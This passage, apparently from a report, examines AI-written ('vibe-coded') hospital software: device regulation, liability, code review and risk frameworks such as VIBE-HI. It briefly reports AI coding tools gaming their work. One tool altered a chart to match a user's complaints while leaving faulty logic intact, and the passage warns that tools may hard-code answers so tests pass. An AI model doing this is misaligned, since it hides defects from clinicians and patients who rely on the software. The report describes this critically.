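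The EU's AI Act also adds duties for high-risk AI systems. Amendments that delay those duties came into force on July 27, 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The European Parliament gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. ComplexDiscovery includes medical devices in the second group.

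These duties should not apply to the nurse's calculator, even though an AI system wrote it. The AI Act covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output, but the calculator only multiplies by 15.

### The United Kingdom: one scribe, two legal answers

Great Britain still uses medical device regulations from 2002, while EU rules apply in Northern Ireland. In Great Britain, a dose calculator would usually be in class I, which lets its maker certify it without an outside assessment. The same program would need that assessment in Northern Ireland.

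In both places a product's status depends on its intended purpose. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 2026) applies this principle to AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up. In two of its examples, the scribe does the same job, summarizing the conversation for the doctor to check. One maker offers its scribe as help with paperwork, so the scribe is not a device. The other scribe is a device because its maker claims that it guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patients' outcomes.

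A disclaimer doesn't stop software from counting as a medical device. In another example, the maker describes its scribe as a documentation aid but includes an "insights" feature that suggests diagnoses, with a warning that it is no substitute for ordinary diagnosis. The MHRA counts this scribe as a device because the maker highlights a medical function. A scribe that orders follow-up tests without asking the clinician is also a device.

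The MHRA expects makers to reconsider whether a product is a medical device whenever they change it. Someone who vibe codes a scribe might not realize that this applies even to a change made with a one-sentence prompt. If a doctor builds a tool that summarizes consultations and then tells the agent to "add the likely diagnosis at the end", the tool now has a medical purpose.

The Royal College of Physicians objected that similar products could be treated differently because of how they are marketed, not how they work in practice. It also worried about leaving responsibility to individual clinicians and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed because the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

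The objection is strongest for people who read the summary later. A doctor who has just seen the patient can compare a draft with her memory and may notice that it leaves out an allergy. A colleague who opens the record a month later was not in the room and relies on the summary as evidence of what happened, whatever the maker promised.

The MHRA has not declared the other scribes safe. It says staff should still consider how to use them safely. On the same day, NHS England sent hospitals and regional health bodies a letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). The MHRA has also set up the National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, announced in September 2025, to advise on new rules. The commission called for evidence on how regulation should change, how to keep patients safe as AI products change, and how to divide responsibility between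 companies, hospitals and clinicians. The call covers AI that people use in care, not the much larger amount of ordinary software that AI can now write.

### What a British hospital may make for itself

The 2002 regulations do not exempt software that hospitals make for themselves, so British hospitals rely on long-standing practice instead. The MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption*, updated in January 2026, tells hospitals to treat the exemption for laboratory tests as covering all devices, including software, until the regulator can change the law.

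The hospital must use the device on its own premises or close by, must not transfer it to another legal entity, and should follow leading practice guidelines. A responsible officer must oversee the devices the hospital makes. Unlike the EU, the MHRA doesn't require the hospital to show that nothing suitable is on the market, so a hospital in Leeds could build its own dose calculator more easily than one in Lyon.

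Sharing a tool counts as a transfer even if it is free. If the nurse sends the link to a friend at another NHS trust and the friend's ward starts using the tool, the nurse's hospital can no longer rely on the exemption. It has put a device on the market and must meet the full requirements for manufacturers. The same applies to a tool that patients take home. The MHRA is considering whether to relax both limits, because hospitals want to share useful devices and more care now happens at home.

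### Rules that apply even if the software is not a device

In England, two safety standards apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. DCB0129 covers organizations that make the software, and DCB0160 covers those that put it into use. Each requires the organization to manage clinical risks, keep a hazard log, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training. A hospital that builds and uses its own calculator must meet both standards.

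These standards could cover much of what the device rules leave out. An AI scribe sold only for paperwork still needs a hazard log, and whoever compiles it would probably ask what happens if the summary omits an allergy. It is less clear whether the standards cover rotas and bed lists, because later guidance narrowed their scope.

Most hospitals can't show that they follow the standards. In Oskrochi and colleagues' data, 70.1% of the tools had no safety documents, so at most three in ten could have complied fully, and some of those may have had only part of the paperwork. Making DCB0129 and DCB0160 mandatory has not been enough to ensure compliance, and amateurs are unlikely to follow them more often than the companies and IT departments that made most of those tools.

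The current versions date from 2018, and NHS England has been reviewing them. A revision that only required more documents might not help, since an AI system could produce a convincing hazard log for the calculator without anyone on the ward having thought about pounds. The clinical safety officer is the useful part, because they can question the nurse and tell her to stop.

Privacy law also applies to software that isn't a medical device if it handles information about identifiable people. A handover list of names and diagnoses therefore raises many more issues than a calculator that stores nothing. In the EU and the UK, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health information extra protection, and organizations usually have to report a serious leak within 72 hours. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals to have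 a suitable contract with any company that handles patient records for them. A hospital may break these rules before the program exists, for example if a doctor pastes real patient notes into a chatbot to show it what the tool should do.

### Software that contains AI and software that AI wrote

Suppose two dose calculators look identical. In one, an AI system wrote a formula that the page applies every time, so once built it is ordinary software. The other sends each child's weight to a language model and displays the dose it returns. Because this calculator contains generative AI, it might give two different doses for the same child, and its behavior might change when the vendor updates the model.

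Regulators are focusing on products like the second. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA had not set out a comprehensive approach to regulating such devices before. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

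The FDA's discussion paper would rate a product's risk on two scales. The first, explained in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), is how independently the product acts, from giving general information to taking actions without supervision. The second is how much harm a wrong output could do. A model that drafts a leaflet about paracetamol would rate low on both scales, while one that sets a child's dose and sends it straight to a pump would rate high.

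The FDA also considers who uses the product. Functions for patients may need tighter controls than functions for clinicians, because patients may be less able to recognize a mistake (Applied Clinical Trials, *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). The FDA's paper (2026) also discusses benchmark tests, clinical confirmation and monitoring after release.

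None of this is a rule yet, and the existing rules still apply. The paper contains 26 questions and proposes no policy change. Comments were due October 19. At the March meeting, Deoras said that software using a language model could meet the fourth condition for decision support if it gave clinicians enough information to review its recommendations independently. That could be difficult, because a model can produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

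Medical device regulators have said very little about ordinary programs written by AI, such as the first calculator. The FDA's software policy and decision-support guidance, the MHRA's advice on scribes and the MDCG's guidance on hospital-made devices contain no special rules for them. The maker has to provide the same evidence as any other maker.

Security agencies have been more direct. In 2024 the French and German cybersecurity agencies, ANSSI and the BSI, jointly advised organizations to assess the risks of AI coding assistants before adopting them and to have developers check the generated code. They also warned that the tools do not replace experienced developers. AI coding systems have improved enormously since then, but the advice to check the code still looks sound, because many working solutions by the best models in 2026 had security flaws. However, the advice covers software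 in general and would not prompt a nurse to ask about weights in pounds.

Regulators have some reason not to write rules about coding tools. Such rules would soon be out of date, and a wrong dose is just as dangerous to a child when a human wrote the formula. But the lack of specific rules is harder on clinicians than on companies. A device company knows that the ordinary rules apply and employs people who understand them. The nurse may never have heard of them, and she is unlikely to check guidance on mobile medical applications to find out whether they apply to her.

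She may not know which kind of calculator she has. Suppose she asks an agent to let staff photograph the weight on a paper chart instead of typing it. The agent might use a traditional text-recognition program, or it might send every photograph to a language model. Both could look the same on the screen, so she would have to ask, or have someone read the code, to know which rules might apply.

### Where legal status and danger come apart

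Whether the law treats hospital software as a medical device depends on its purpose, while its danger depends on what people rely on it for, so software can be dangerous without legally being a medical device, or be one and pose little danger.

| Software | Legal status | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program that manages doctors' shifts | Not a device in the United States | Nobody on the night shift can resuscitate a newborn |
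| Program that schedules beds | Not a device in the United States | A patient with influenza goes into a bay of patients having chemotherapy |
| AI scribe that drafts discharge letters for a doctor to review, sold for paperwork | Not a device in Great Britain | The letter omits a procedure, and the family doctor misses a complication |
| Body mass index calculator for clinicians | The FDA probably won't enforce its device rules | A patient gets slightly wrong advice about weight |
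| Phone light promoted for examining patients | Can be a device in the United States | The light fails, and the doctor picks up another one |

The first three programs can contribute to a death, yet their makers have no device rules to follow. The third is the most troubling because so much can depend on a discharge summary, as HSSIB's case of the missing bile duct procedure shows. A doctor reviewing the draft should catch an omission, but may miss it when signing 30 letters at the end of a shift.

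A maker who stretches these categories could still face regulation. A program that only assigns patients to empty beds is administrative. If the hospital adds a feature that identifies infectious patients and chooses where to isolate them, the program's purpose starts to look like preventing disease. The feature might make patients safer but also turn an unregulated program into a device, so a hospital that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to leave it out.

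Official clearance does not remove the danger either. The Picis calculator's entry in the government database includes a warning that the software doesn't check whether the dose a clinician enters is appropriate. That limit is reasonable for a tool that trained clinicians use with care, but a ward that trusted the calculator to catch mistakes because it was FDA-cleared would be worse off than one that distrusted it.

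AECL legally sold the Therac-25 to American hospitals without a full FDA safety review, because the machine counted as equivalent to earlier ones. One of these was the Therac-20, whose protective circuits had kept the same software bug from hurting anyone.

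## Who understands the code and answers for it

One programmer wrote the Therac-25's software, and he left AECL in 1986, the year of the overdoses in Tyler. Somebody had understood that code, and it still killed patients. Vibe-coded software starts in a worse position because nobody has ever understood it. Many engineers therefore insist that someone must understand safety-critical code before it is used on patients. It is less clear what that person has to understand and how many mistakes they would catch.

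### Code that somebody could explain

Willison's 2025 "golden rule" for AI-written production code was that he wouldn't add it to a project "if I couldn't explain exactly what it does to somebody else". Following the rule takes more than reading the code, because a doctor could scroll through 400 lines of Python and still be unable to explain them. Explaining code also lets the listener ask questions. If the nurse had to explain her dose calculator to a pharmacist, the pharmacist could ask what ensures that the weight is in kilograms.

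Alqheedan and Alzughaibi call the loss of this understanding "comprehension abdication". Programmers have always relied on code they haven't read, such as libraries and operating systems, but in ordinary development the team can read and change the code it wrote itself. In vibe coding, the maker hasn't read the program itself, so they can't explain it, can't predict how it will fail, and can change it only by asking the AI again.

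The outside packages that generated code depends on may be less trustworthy too. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite a 2025 study of 16 models in which 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. Of the invented names, 43% came up repeatedly, so an attacker could publish a malicious package under one of them. Today's agents run their code and would detect a missing package, but they might not detect a malicious one.

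Alqheedan and Alzughaibi propose measuring "comprehension coverage", the share of the code that the responsible person can explain. For the riskiest tools, they want an engineer who can explain 100% of it. A percentage is crude because it counts every line equally. The nurse could soon learn to explain the line that multiplies by 15 and the hundred lines that arrange the page, but the danger might be in the two lines that turn "7,5" into 75.

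### Is an agent like another team?

Willison's comparison with another team's image-resizing service is a good argument against demanding that he read all the code, since few people would call it reckless to rely on such a service. But he acknowledged that Claude Code has no reputation to lose and "can't take accountability for what it's done".

Reputation offers less protection than this reply suggests. AECL had a reputation to protect, yet one of its engineers reportedly told a hospital that the Therac-25 could not overdose anyone. A failure also damages a reputation only once people notice it and trace it to its source, which took about seven years with QRISK2. The company that sells the agent also has a reputation, even if the agent doesn't.

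More usefully, the other team has people who know why the service works as it does. If a colleague tells them that some weights arrive in pounds, they will know what to check. If the image service misbehaved, Willison could open its code and look for the reason. That works for him because he can read code and a badly resized picture looks wrong. The nurse can't read the code, and a mistaken dose of 660 mg looks like a correct one.

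An agent could supply some of the missing understanding. A new session can read 400 lines in a minute and describe what they do, perhaps more accurately than a tired programmer would. A pharmacist can check the rule about kilograms if the description is in plain language. A formal proof is better than any reader at checking a property that somebody has written down. So the person who "understands the code" may not need to follow each line.

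Somebody still has to know how the program behaves with every input staff might give it, recognize when staff are using it outside its limits, and be able to find out what went wrong after an incident. A children's pharmacist with a programmer on call could do this for a dose calculator. A nurse who can only ask the agent to "fix it" could not, and neither could a skilled engineer who had never worked on a ward.

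### Why people stop checking

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Willison borrowed the phrase to describe his own growing trust in code he hadn't read.

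It is often sensible to trust software more after it has worked, but only if someone can tell whether it worked. Users see when a web page crashes, so a month without crashes is evidence that the page is reliable. If the calculator shows a wrong dose and nobody compares it with the child's chart, the ward counts the wrong dose as a success.

Even careful checking can end too early. Suppose the nurse compares every result with the chart, and one weight in 50 is in pounds. Most people would stop after 50 correct results in a row, but she has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of getting that many without seeing the error.

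The ward could instead decide in advance to check a fixed share of doses at random, even if no errors turn up. If staff used the calculator 40 times a day and checked one dose in ten, they would make 120 checks in a month and have a 91% chance of catching at least one weight entered in pounds. But the calculator would have shown about 24 wrong doses by then. Random checks can reveal that a tool is unsafe, but they can't protect the children whose doses go unchecked in the meantime.

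### How much human review achieves

A person who does check may trust the machine too much to see the error. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite research reviews from 2010 and 2012 on automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices and which simple training does little to reduce. This bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine didn't flag. A nurse might give 660 mg because the screen shows it, although the chart records a weight of 20 kg. Or she might not question a dose because the computer raised no alarm.

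Reviewers also run out of time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of proposed changes that received | Before | After |
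|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves silently may have read the code carefully or not at all. Even before the surge, when people wrote the code, about half of all changes got only a silent approval, so "a person reviewed it" was already a weaker statement than it sounds.

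The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes, and authors didn't rush to repair AI-written changes after merging them. For ordinary business software, this may partly be because the lost reviews weren't catching much. But people reverse a change only when they notice something wrong, and He and colleagues point out that their measures don't capture defects or incidents. The QRISK2 error went unnoticed for years, so the reversal rate would not have revealed it during that time.

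Using AI to review code doesn't remove the pressure on people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and survey responses from 2,590. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty in keeping up. Some still found it useful because it dealt with small defects, leaving them free to consider a change's purpose and design. Of those surveyed, 71% said their reviews had shifted toward such questions, and 56% said they now spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

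This is a good direction for hospital software because the calculator's worst fault is in its purpose, not its arithmetic. But half the developers told Newman and colleagues that reviewing had become less valuable for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed. If reviewers learn less, in ten years fewer people may be able to spot a subtle fault.

Developers found it most helpful when organizations supported review properly and required authors to do more checking before asking a colleague to review their code. Authors don't always do that checking. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey, reviewers reported that AI-written submissions had added to the pressure from the volume of code to review. The few who added comments were most bothered by submissions that nobody seemed to take responsibility for, or that just repeated a tool's output.

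A hospital could have the same problem. A pharmacist who reviews one calculator has time to think about it, but the 178 NHS organizations in Oskrochi and colleagues' study reported about 83 digital tools each, mostly without safety documents. If staff can each make another tool in an evening, the safety officer will have to choose which ones to examine, or sign forms without reading them.

### Misplaced confidence

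Skilled developers also misjudge how AI affects their speed. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it.

In February, METR (2026) reported that the earlier slowdown had not reappeared in a larger experiment, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, but both ranges of uncertainty included no effect.

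METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble judging how long a task had taken. METR calls the result very weak evidence for the size of the gain.

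Nobody has repeated the comparison between developers' estimated and measured speed with the newest tools, but there are hints that people still overestimate how much AI helps them. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had helped them. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast, although they estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

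This evidence bears only indirectly on hospitals, because misjudging one's speed is different from misjudging whether a program is safe. The 2023 experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and trusted it more bears on them more directly. Together, the two studies are a reason not to accept a builder's confidence as evidence of safety, even when the builder is an expert.

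### Clinicians, safety officers and manufacturers

If the child gets 660 mg, several people may have to explain themselves. Philosophers have described a "responsibility gap", in which a machine learns to do something that nobody wrote or could have predicted, so it seems unfair to blame anyone. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi apply the idea to clinicians who deploy code they can't explain, and argue that these clinicians no longer hold responsibility for the code because they lack the knowledge that responsibility requires.

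That fairly describes the builder's ability to answer questions, but it is a poor guide to who is to blame. Someone who gives patients a drug without knowing what is in it is more to blame for not knowing. The nurse's calculator is also an ordinary program that gives the same result for the same inputs. She chose to let colleagues use it untested, and the AI system had no part in that choice.

A clinician answers to her professional regulator for the care she gives, whatever she consulted. The colleague who typed "44" would have to explain why she didn't query the dose, and the nurse would have to explain why she offered the ward an unchecked tool. If the family sued for negligence, they would have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. The hospital would normally pay any damages, since employers are liable for their staff's negligence at work.

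In England, the clinical safety officer answers for the judgment that the hospital has found the ways the software could hurt someone and has reduced the risk enough. The officer doesn't need to read Python for that, but must know that the tool exists. Grimes and Oskrochi, in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, write that many clinicians are unaware of their legal obligations for digital tools and believe that good intentions will protect them. They want safety officers to have dedicated time and training. They sell compliance services, but the missing documents in so many NHS organizations support their complaint.

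A manufacturer answers for its product, including the requirements, the evidence and the response to reported faults. A hospital that makes its own software takes on those duties in addition to the ones it already has. A customer can normally question a company's hazard log, but a home-made tool has no customer to do so.

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi suggest a register that gives each tool's purpose, risk tier, owner and review date, so that someone can answer for it. Tools that handle patients' records would need both a clinical and an engineering owner. A register takes little effort, and would have helped AECL if it had required a successor who knew the code. But it depends on staff declaring what they make. In a 2025 survey that the paper cites, only 29% of 650 hospital leaders had enforced policies for tracking even their AI systems.

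### The new European liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defective products cause, even if they took every care, so an injured patient may not have to prove that anyone was careless. It replaces a 1985 law that left it uncertain whether software was a product, and it explicitly includes software, whether it runs on a device or over the internet. The new rules apply to products that first reach the market or enter service from December 9, 2026, so a calculator already on a ward by then stays under the old ones. Each country has to write the directive into its own law. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that Germany's version covers apps and AI systems from the same date.

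A public hospital that never sells anything could still be liable. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extend the directive to products made for a publicly funded service. They give medical devices as an example of products that may go into use without being sold first. A hospital in Munich that made its own dose calculator and used it on patients would therefore probably count as the calculator's manufacturer.

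Suppose that calculator ignores commas, and a nurse who types a baby's weight as "7,5" gets a dose of 1,125 mg instead of 112.5 mg. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account reasonably foreseeable use. Germans write decimals with a comma, so this use is easy to foresee. The hospital could try several defenses:

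- It could argue that the nurse should have noticed. Another person's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient.
- It could point to a notice on the page that staff use the tool at their own risk. A manufacturer can't limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so a notice wouldn't help much.
- It could plead that it never read the code and didn't know about the fault. The directive does excuse defects that nobody could have discovered, unless a country chooses otherwise, but the test is the state of scientific and technical knowledge, not what this maker knew. Anyone could have found the fault by typing "7,5".
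- It could say that the fault arrived later, when an agent changed the page. That defense fails for software updates within the manufacturer's control.

The family would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume that the product was defective if the hospital withholds relevant evidence, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the family shows that it is likely. The hospital may rebut any of these presumptions. Test records can help with this, but a vibe coder may have only a chat history, which a court can order them to hand over.

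The directive changes little for unpaid developers because it exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity. Posting code in a public repository doesn't by itself count as commercial, so the volunteers who maintain AAPS should be exempt. If a company builds their code into a product, an injured user can claim under the directive against the company but not the volunteers. The exemption ends if the developer charges money, or takes users' personal data in return and uses it for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Unpaid developers can still be sued under ordinary national negligence law.

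It is unclear what the company behind the coding agent would owe. The recitals treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers of those systems, but a court would have to decide whether code that an agent wrote to order is a defective component made by that company or the work of whoever asked for it. EU lawmakers are divided over whether to revive separate liability rules for AI, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

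None of this helps a family that never learns a software calculator was involved, which may happen if the hospital records the overdose as a nurse's mistake. The family has three years to sue from when it knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is liable. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product entered the market or service, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

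## Where to draw the line

A court may take years to decide who pays for a wrong dose, but a hospital needs a rule when somebody asks to use a program whose code nobody has read. People who write about vibe coding have proposed several rules, which give different results for tools that clinicians have already built.

### Six rules

In their strictest forms, the rules are:

- Never in health care: nobody may vibe code health software, whatever it is for.
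- Author only: people may vibe code a program if its failure could hurt nobody but themselves.
- Device status: people may vibe code a program unless the law treats it as a medical device.
- Competent reader: staff may use AI-written code once somebody able to spot its mistakes has read it.
- Worst consequence: the most serious thing that could go wrong decides, even if the program looks harmless in every other way.
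- Evidence: staff may use a program if there is good evidence that it is safe enough for their purpose, whoever or whatever wrote the code.

Japeto's *Why “Vibe Coding” Has No Place in Healthcare Software* rules out vibe coding in healthcare entirely. But Japeto, which sells software, defines vibe coding as shipping code without formal review, compliance work or a clinical risk assessment, so a nurse who arranged all three for her dose calculator would no longer be vibe coding. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors and security managers, puts healthcare platforms in a "red light" group with financial systems, where it says organizations should restrict or prohibit vibe coding. It would still accept thoroughly reviewed code with full traceability, which amounts to agentic programming.

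Willison's 2025 advice to beginners is the best-known version of the author-only rule. *Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026), written by clinicians who vibe code themselves, starts from a similar idea and sorts tools into three tiers. The lowest tier covers personal tools that hold no patient data and have no bearing on clinical decisions. These need only the builder's own testing and judgment, plus notes on the prompts and logic. The next tier covers a team's administrative tools, such as a scheduler. A second person should review the tool's logic, a named person should maintain it, and the builder should tell the hospital's IT or information governance team. The paper rules out vibe coding high-stakes regulated devices, or "any function where failure could lead to patient harm", without the involvement of someone with technical knowledge.

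Regulators come closest to drawing the line at medical devices, because they don't require device evidence for other software. But they don't recommend building that other software from code nobody has read, and England's safety standards apply to health software whether or not it is a device.

*AI-Assisted Development*, a chapter in pacharanero's handbook for clinicians, clearly states the reader rule. It recommends vibe coding for prototypes and personal tools but not for clinical software, where the developer has to read the code.

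The engineer alexandrelheinen also rates a task by its worst consequence, but he adds a second rating for novelty, meaning how unfamiliar the task is to the model, and goes by the higher of the two. A paracetamol calculator is a very familiar task for a model, but a mistake could injure a child, so he would rule out vibe coding one. He argues that reliability in safety-critical work is "a property you have to prove, not observe".

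The evidence rule appeals to researchers, who judge a method by whether its results hold up. In *Rapid Development of Omics Data Analysis Applications through Vibe Coding*, Meyer (2025) argues that automated tests, reproducibility checks and benchmark comparisons should be standard for vibe coded scientific tools. He adds that someone must check the tests for answers the AI has hard-coded, and that users still need to understand the calculation. Innolitics applies the same reasoning to medical devices when it advises companies to gather evidence for a prototype instead of rewriting it.

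### VIBE-HI

The most detailed version of the worst-consequence rule is VIBE-HI, the framework that Alqheedan and Alzughaibi designed for clinicians who vibe code. The clinician answers four questions about the proposed tool on a form, which then goes to a hospital committee.

| Question | Lower-risk answer | Higher-risk answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it handle identifiable patient information? | No: Green or Yellow | Yes: at least Orange |
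| Does its output inform a treatment decision? | No: Green or Yellow | Yes: Orange or Red |
| Can the clinician check the output independently? | Yes: a lower tier | Staff act on it unchecked: Red |
| How many people does it affect? | One person: Green | An institution: at least Yellow |

The tool goes into the highest tier that any one answer triggers, so low-risk answers can't offset a high-risk one. The dose calculator stores no patient information, which alone would make it Green. A whole ward uses it, which would make it Yellow. But it tells staff how much medicine to give, and some of them act on the figure without checking it, so it is Red. If the form instead scored the tiers from 1 to 4 and averaged them, the calculator's answers of 1, 2, 4 and 4 would give 2.75, which is below Orange (3).

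The tier then decides how much of the work the clinician may do.

| Tier | Example | Clinician's role | Main conditions | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A personal study aid | Builds a prototype for their own use | Log of prompts, basic security | The builder |
| Yellow | A teaching app with many users and no patient data | Develops it, with peer review | Security scan, check of outside packages | An owner in the department |
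| Orange | A department's tool that holds patient information | Develops it jointly with software engineers | Formal testing, privacy check, IEC 62304 if it is a device | A clinical owner and an engineering owner |
| Red | Treatment advice inside the electronic health record | Supplies the requirements only | Engineers write and validate the code under IEC 62304 | The institution |

This scheme leaves very little room for strict vibe coding. Peers review the code of a Yellow tool, and engineers help write an Orange one. Even in Green, the builder is supposed to be able to explain most of a small program, which a nurse who can't program could not do for her own study aid. But Alqheedan and Alzughaibi's worked example of a Green tool requires only a log of prompts and basic security.

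Nobody has tested VIBE-HI in a hospital. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi built it from published research, tried it on a few published tools and one hypothetical system, and themselves judged the results sensible. They acknowledge that they don't know whether two people would put the same tool in the same tier, or whether tools in the higher tiers cause more harm. They plan to ask a panel of experts to agree on the tiers, then have people rate a larger set of real tools independently. They also expect that moving borderline tools up a tier will burden some harmless ones.

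Two clinicians might disagree about the dose calculator, for example. A nurse can check a 300 mg dose for a 20 kg child in ten seconds, so one clinician could call the output easy to verify and choose Orange. Another could choose Red because hardly anyone checks on a busy night.

The questions also don't cover how severe an injury could be. A rota program that holds no patient information and makes no treatment decisions would be Yellow, even if it could leave a night shift with nobody able to resuscitate a newborn. A junior doctor's private to-do list would be Orange if it contained patients' names, and she would need a software engineer to help build it. The list needs protection, but the rota program could cause a death. A fifth question about the worst possible injury, like the one behind the safety classes in IEC 62304, would correct this.

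### How clinicians built and checked their tools

Meyer, a computational biologist at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, built a website for proteomics, the study of the proteins in a sample. The site takes a table of protein measurements from two groups of samples and finds the proteins that differ. In four prompts, he described the tool, reported an error, asked for a filter for poor samples, and asked for tidier charts. The job took less than ten minutes, cost $1.96 and produced about 1,400 lines of code. Meyer wrote none of the code, but his first prompt named the statistical methods he wanted, which an amateur could not have done.

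To check the website, he loaded data from two published studies he had co-written and compared its charts with the originals. They matched closely, and the site picked out the same seven weak samples that he and his co-authors had removed by hand in one of the studies. This is reasonable evidence that the main calculations work, but weaker evidence about details, since one misplaced protein among thousands would not stand out on a chart.

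Julian (2026), whose engineers build software for sale, objects in *Vibe-Reporting Comes to Omics?* to calling the result a fully functional platform. He describes a further check on 1,000 artificial proteins with known answers that compared only ten rows of processed values. He also recounts how Meyer, on another project, used a vibe-coded tool to debug a neural network and kept telling the AI what looked wrong. The AI changed the picture to suit his comments and left the faulty logic alone. Meyer noticed because he understood that kind of network. Someone who checks a dose calculator only by looking at its screen could miss a faulty calculation in the same way.

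The next tool is in daily hospital use. In brachytherapy, doctors place radioactive material inside or beside a tumor, sometimes as tiny seeds that stay in the body. *AI-assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* (Wang, Beaudry and colleagues, 2026) describes how a physicist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York replaced the program that tracked these seeds from delivery to implant or disposal. The physicist had never built a web application. Claude Code wrote all of the new program from 115 prompts, and the work took about 13 hours of the physicist's time.

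For each feature, the physicist described what was needed and the agent drafted a plan in plain language. The physicist corrected and approved the plan, let the agent write the code, and then tried the feature as a user would. The physicist never read the code but reviewed every intended change, which Karpathy did not do. Five colleagues gave the new program a median score of 95 out of 100 for ease of use, compared with 32.5 for the old one.

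Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no outside engineer reviewed the code and that it has no automated tests. They regard the inventory as a fairly low-risk tool and do not extend their conclusions to software that calculates doses or plans treatment.

One of their own tests shows how easily a tool can move toward that boundary. Colleagues with little coding experience each changed the program in under ten minutes, and one changed the equation for how the seeds' radioactivity decays with a single prompt. Iodine-125 seeds lose half their strength in about 59 days and palladium-103 seeds in 17. If an edit applied palladium's rate to iodine, a batch 30 days old would show 29% of its original strength instead of 70%. A physicist would probably notice that. An edit that miscounted the batch's age by two days would change the figure by only about 2%, and without automated tests it could go unnoticed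 for years. The hospital also measures each batch's strength itself, which gives staff another chance to catch a mistake.

The laser eye surgery tool does come close to treatment. In an operation called SMILE, a surgeon uses a laser to cut a thin lens-shaped piece out of the cornea. Surgeons use a formula called a nomogram to adjust the numbers they enter into the laser, because the eye doesn't respond exactly as the machine predicts. In *Codeless Development of a Customized SMILE Nomogram Using a Large Language Model*, Jun, Ryu and Yoo (2025) had ChatGPT-4 derive such a formula from past operations at a center in South Korea and turn it into a web page.

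They checked the formula well. They derived it from 950 of the 1,268 eyes and tested it on the other 318, keeping both eyes of each patient in the same group so that the test was fair. They also ran the same analysis in two standard statistics programs. For the main correction, the average error was about 0.31 diopters (the unit of lens strength) in all three analyses, against 0.43 for a simple older rule. The paper contradicts itself on astigmatism, because the older rule is described as less accurate in the text but has the smaller average error in its summary of errors, 0.18 diopters against 0.25.

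Jun and colleagues checked the web page much less. They confirmed that it ran without errors in three browsers. One of their prompts asked ChatGPT to prefill the input boxes with measurements from a randomly chosen past case. A surgeon who forgot to replace one of them would get a result based partly on another patient's eye. In the equivalent formula from one of the statistics programs, a leftover value for the direction of astigmatism would shift the setting by about 0.16 diopters, too little to look wrong.

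The paper recommends that the surgeon confirm every value and that other clinics derive their own formulas instead of using the paper's. The study used old records, so no operation depended on the web page. But the page is public, and a surgeon elsewhere could use it without having read that advice.

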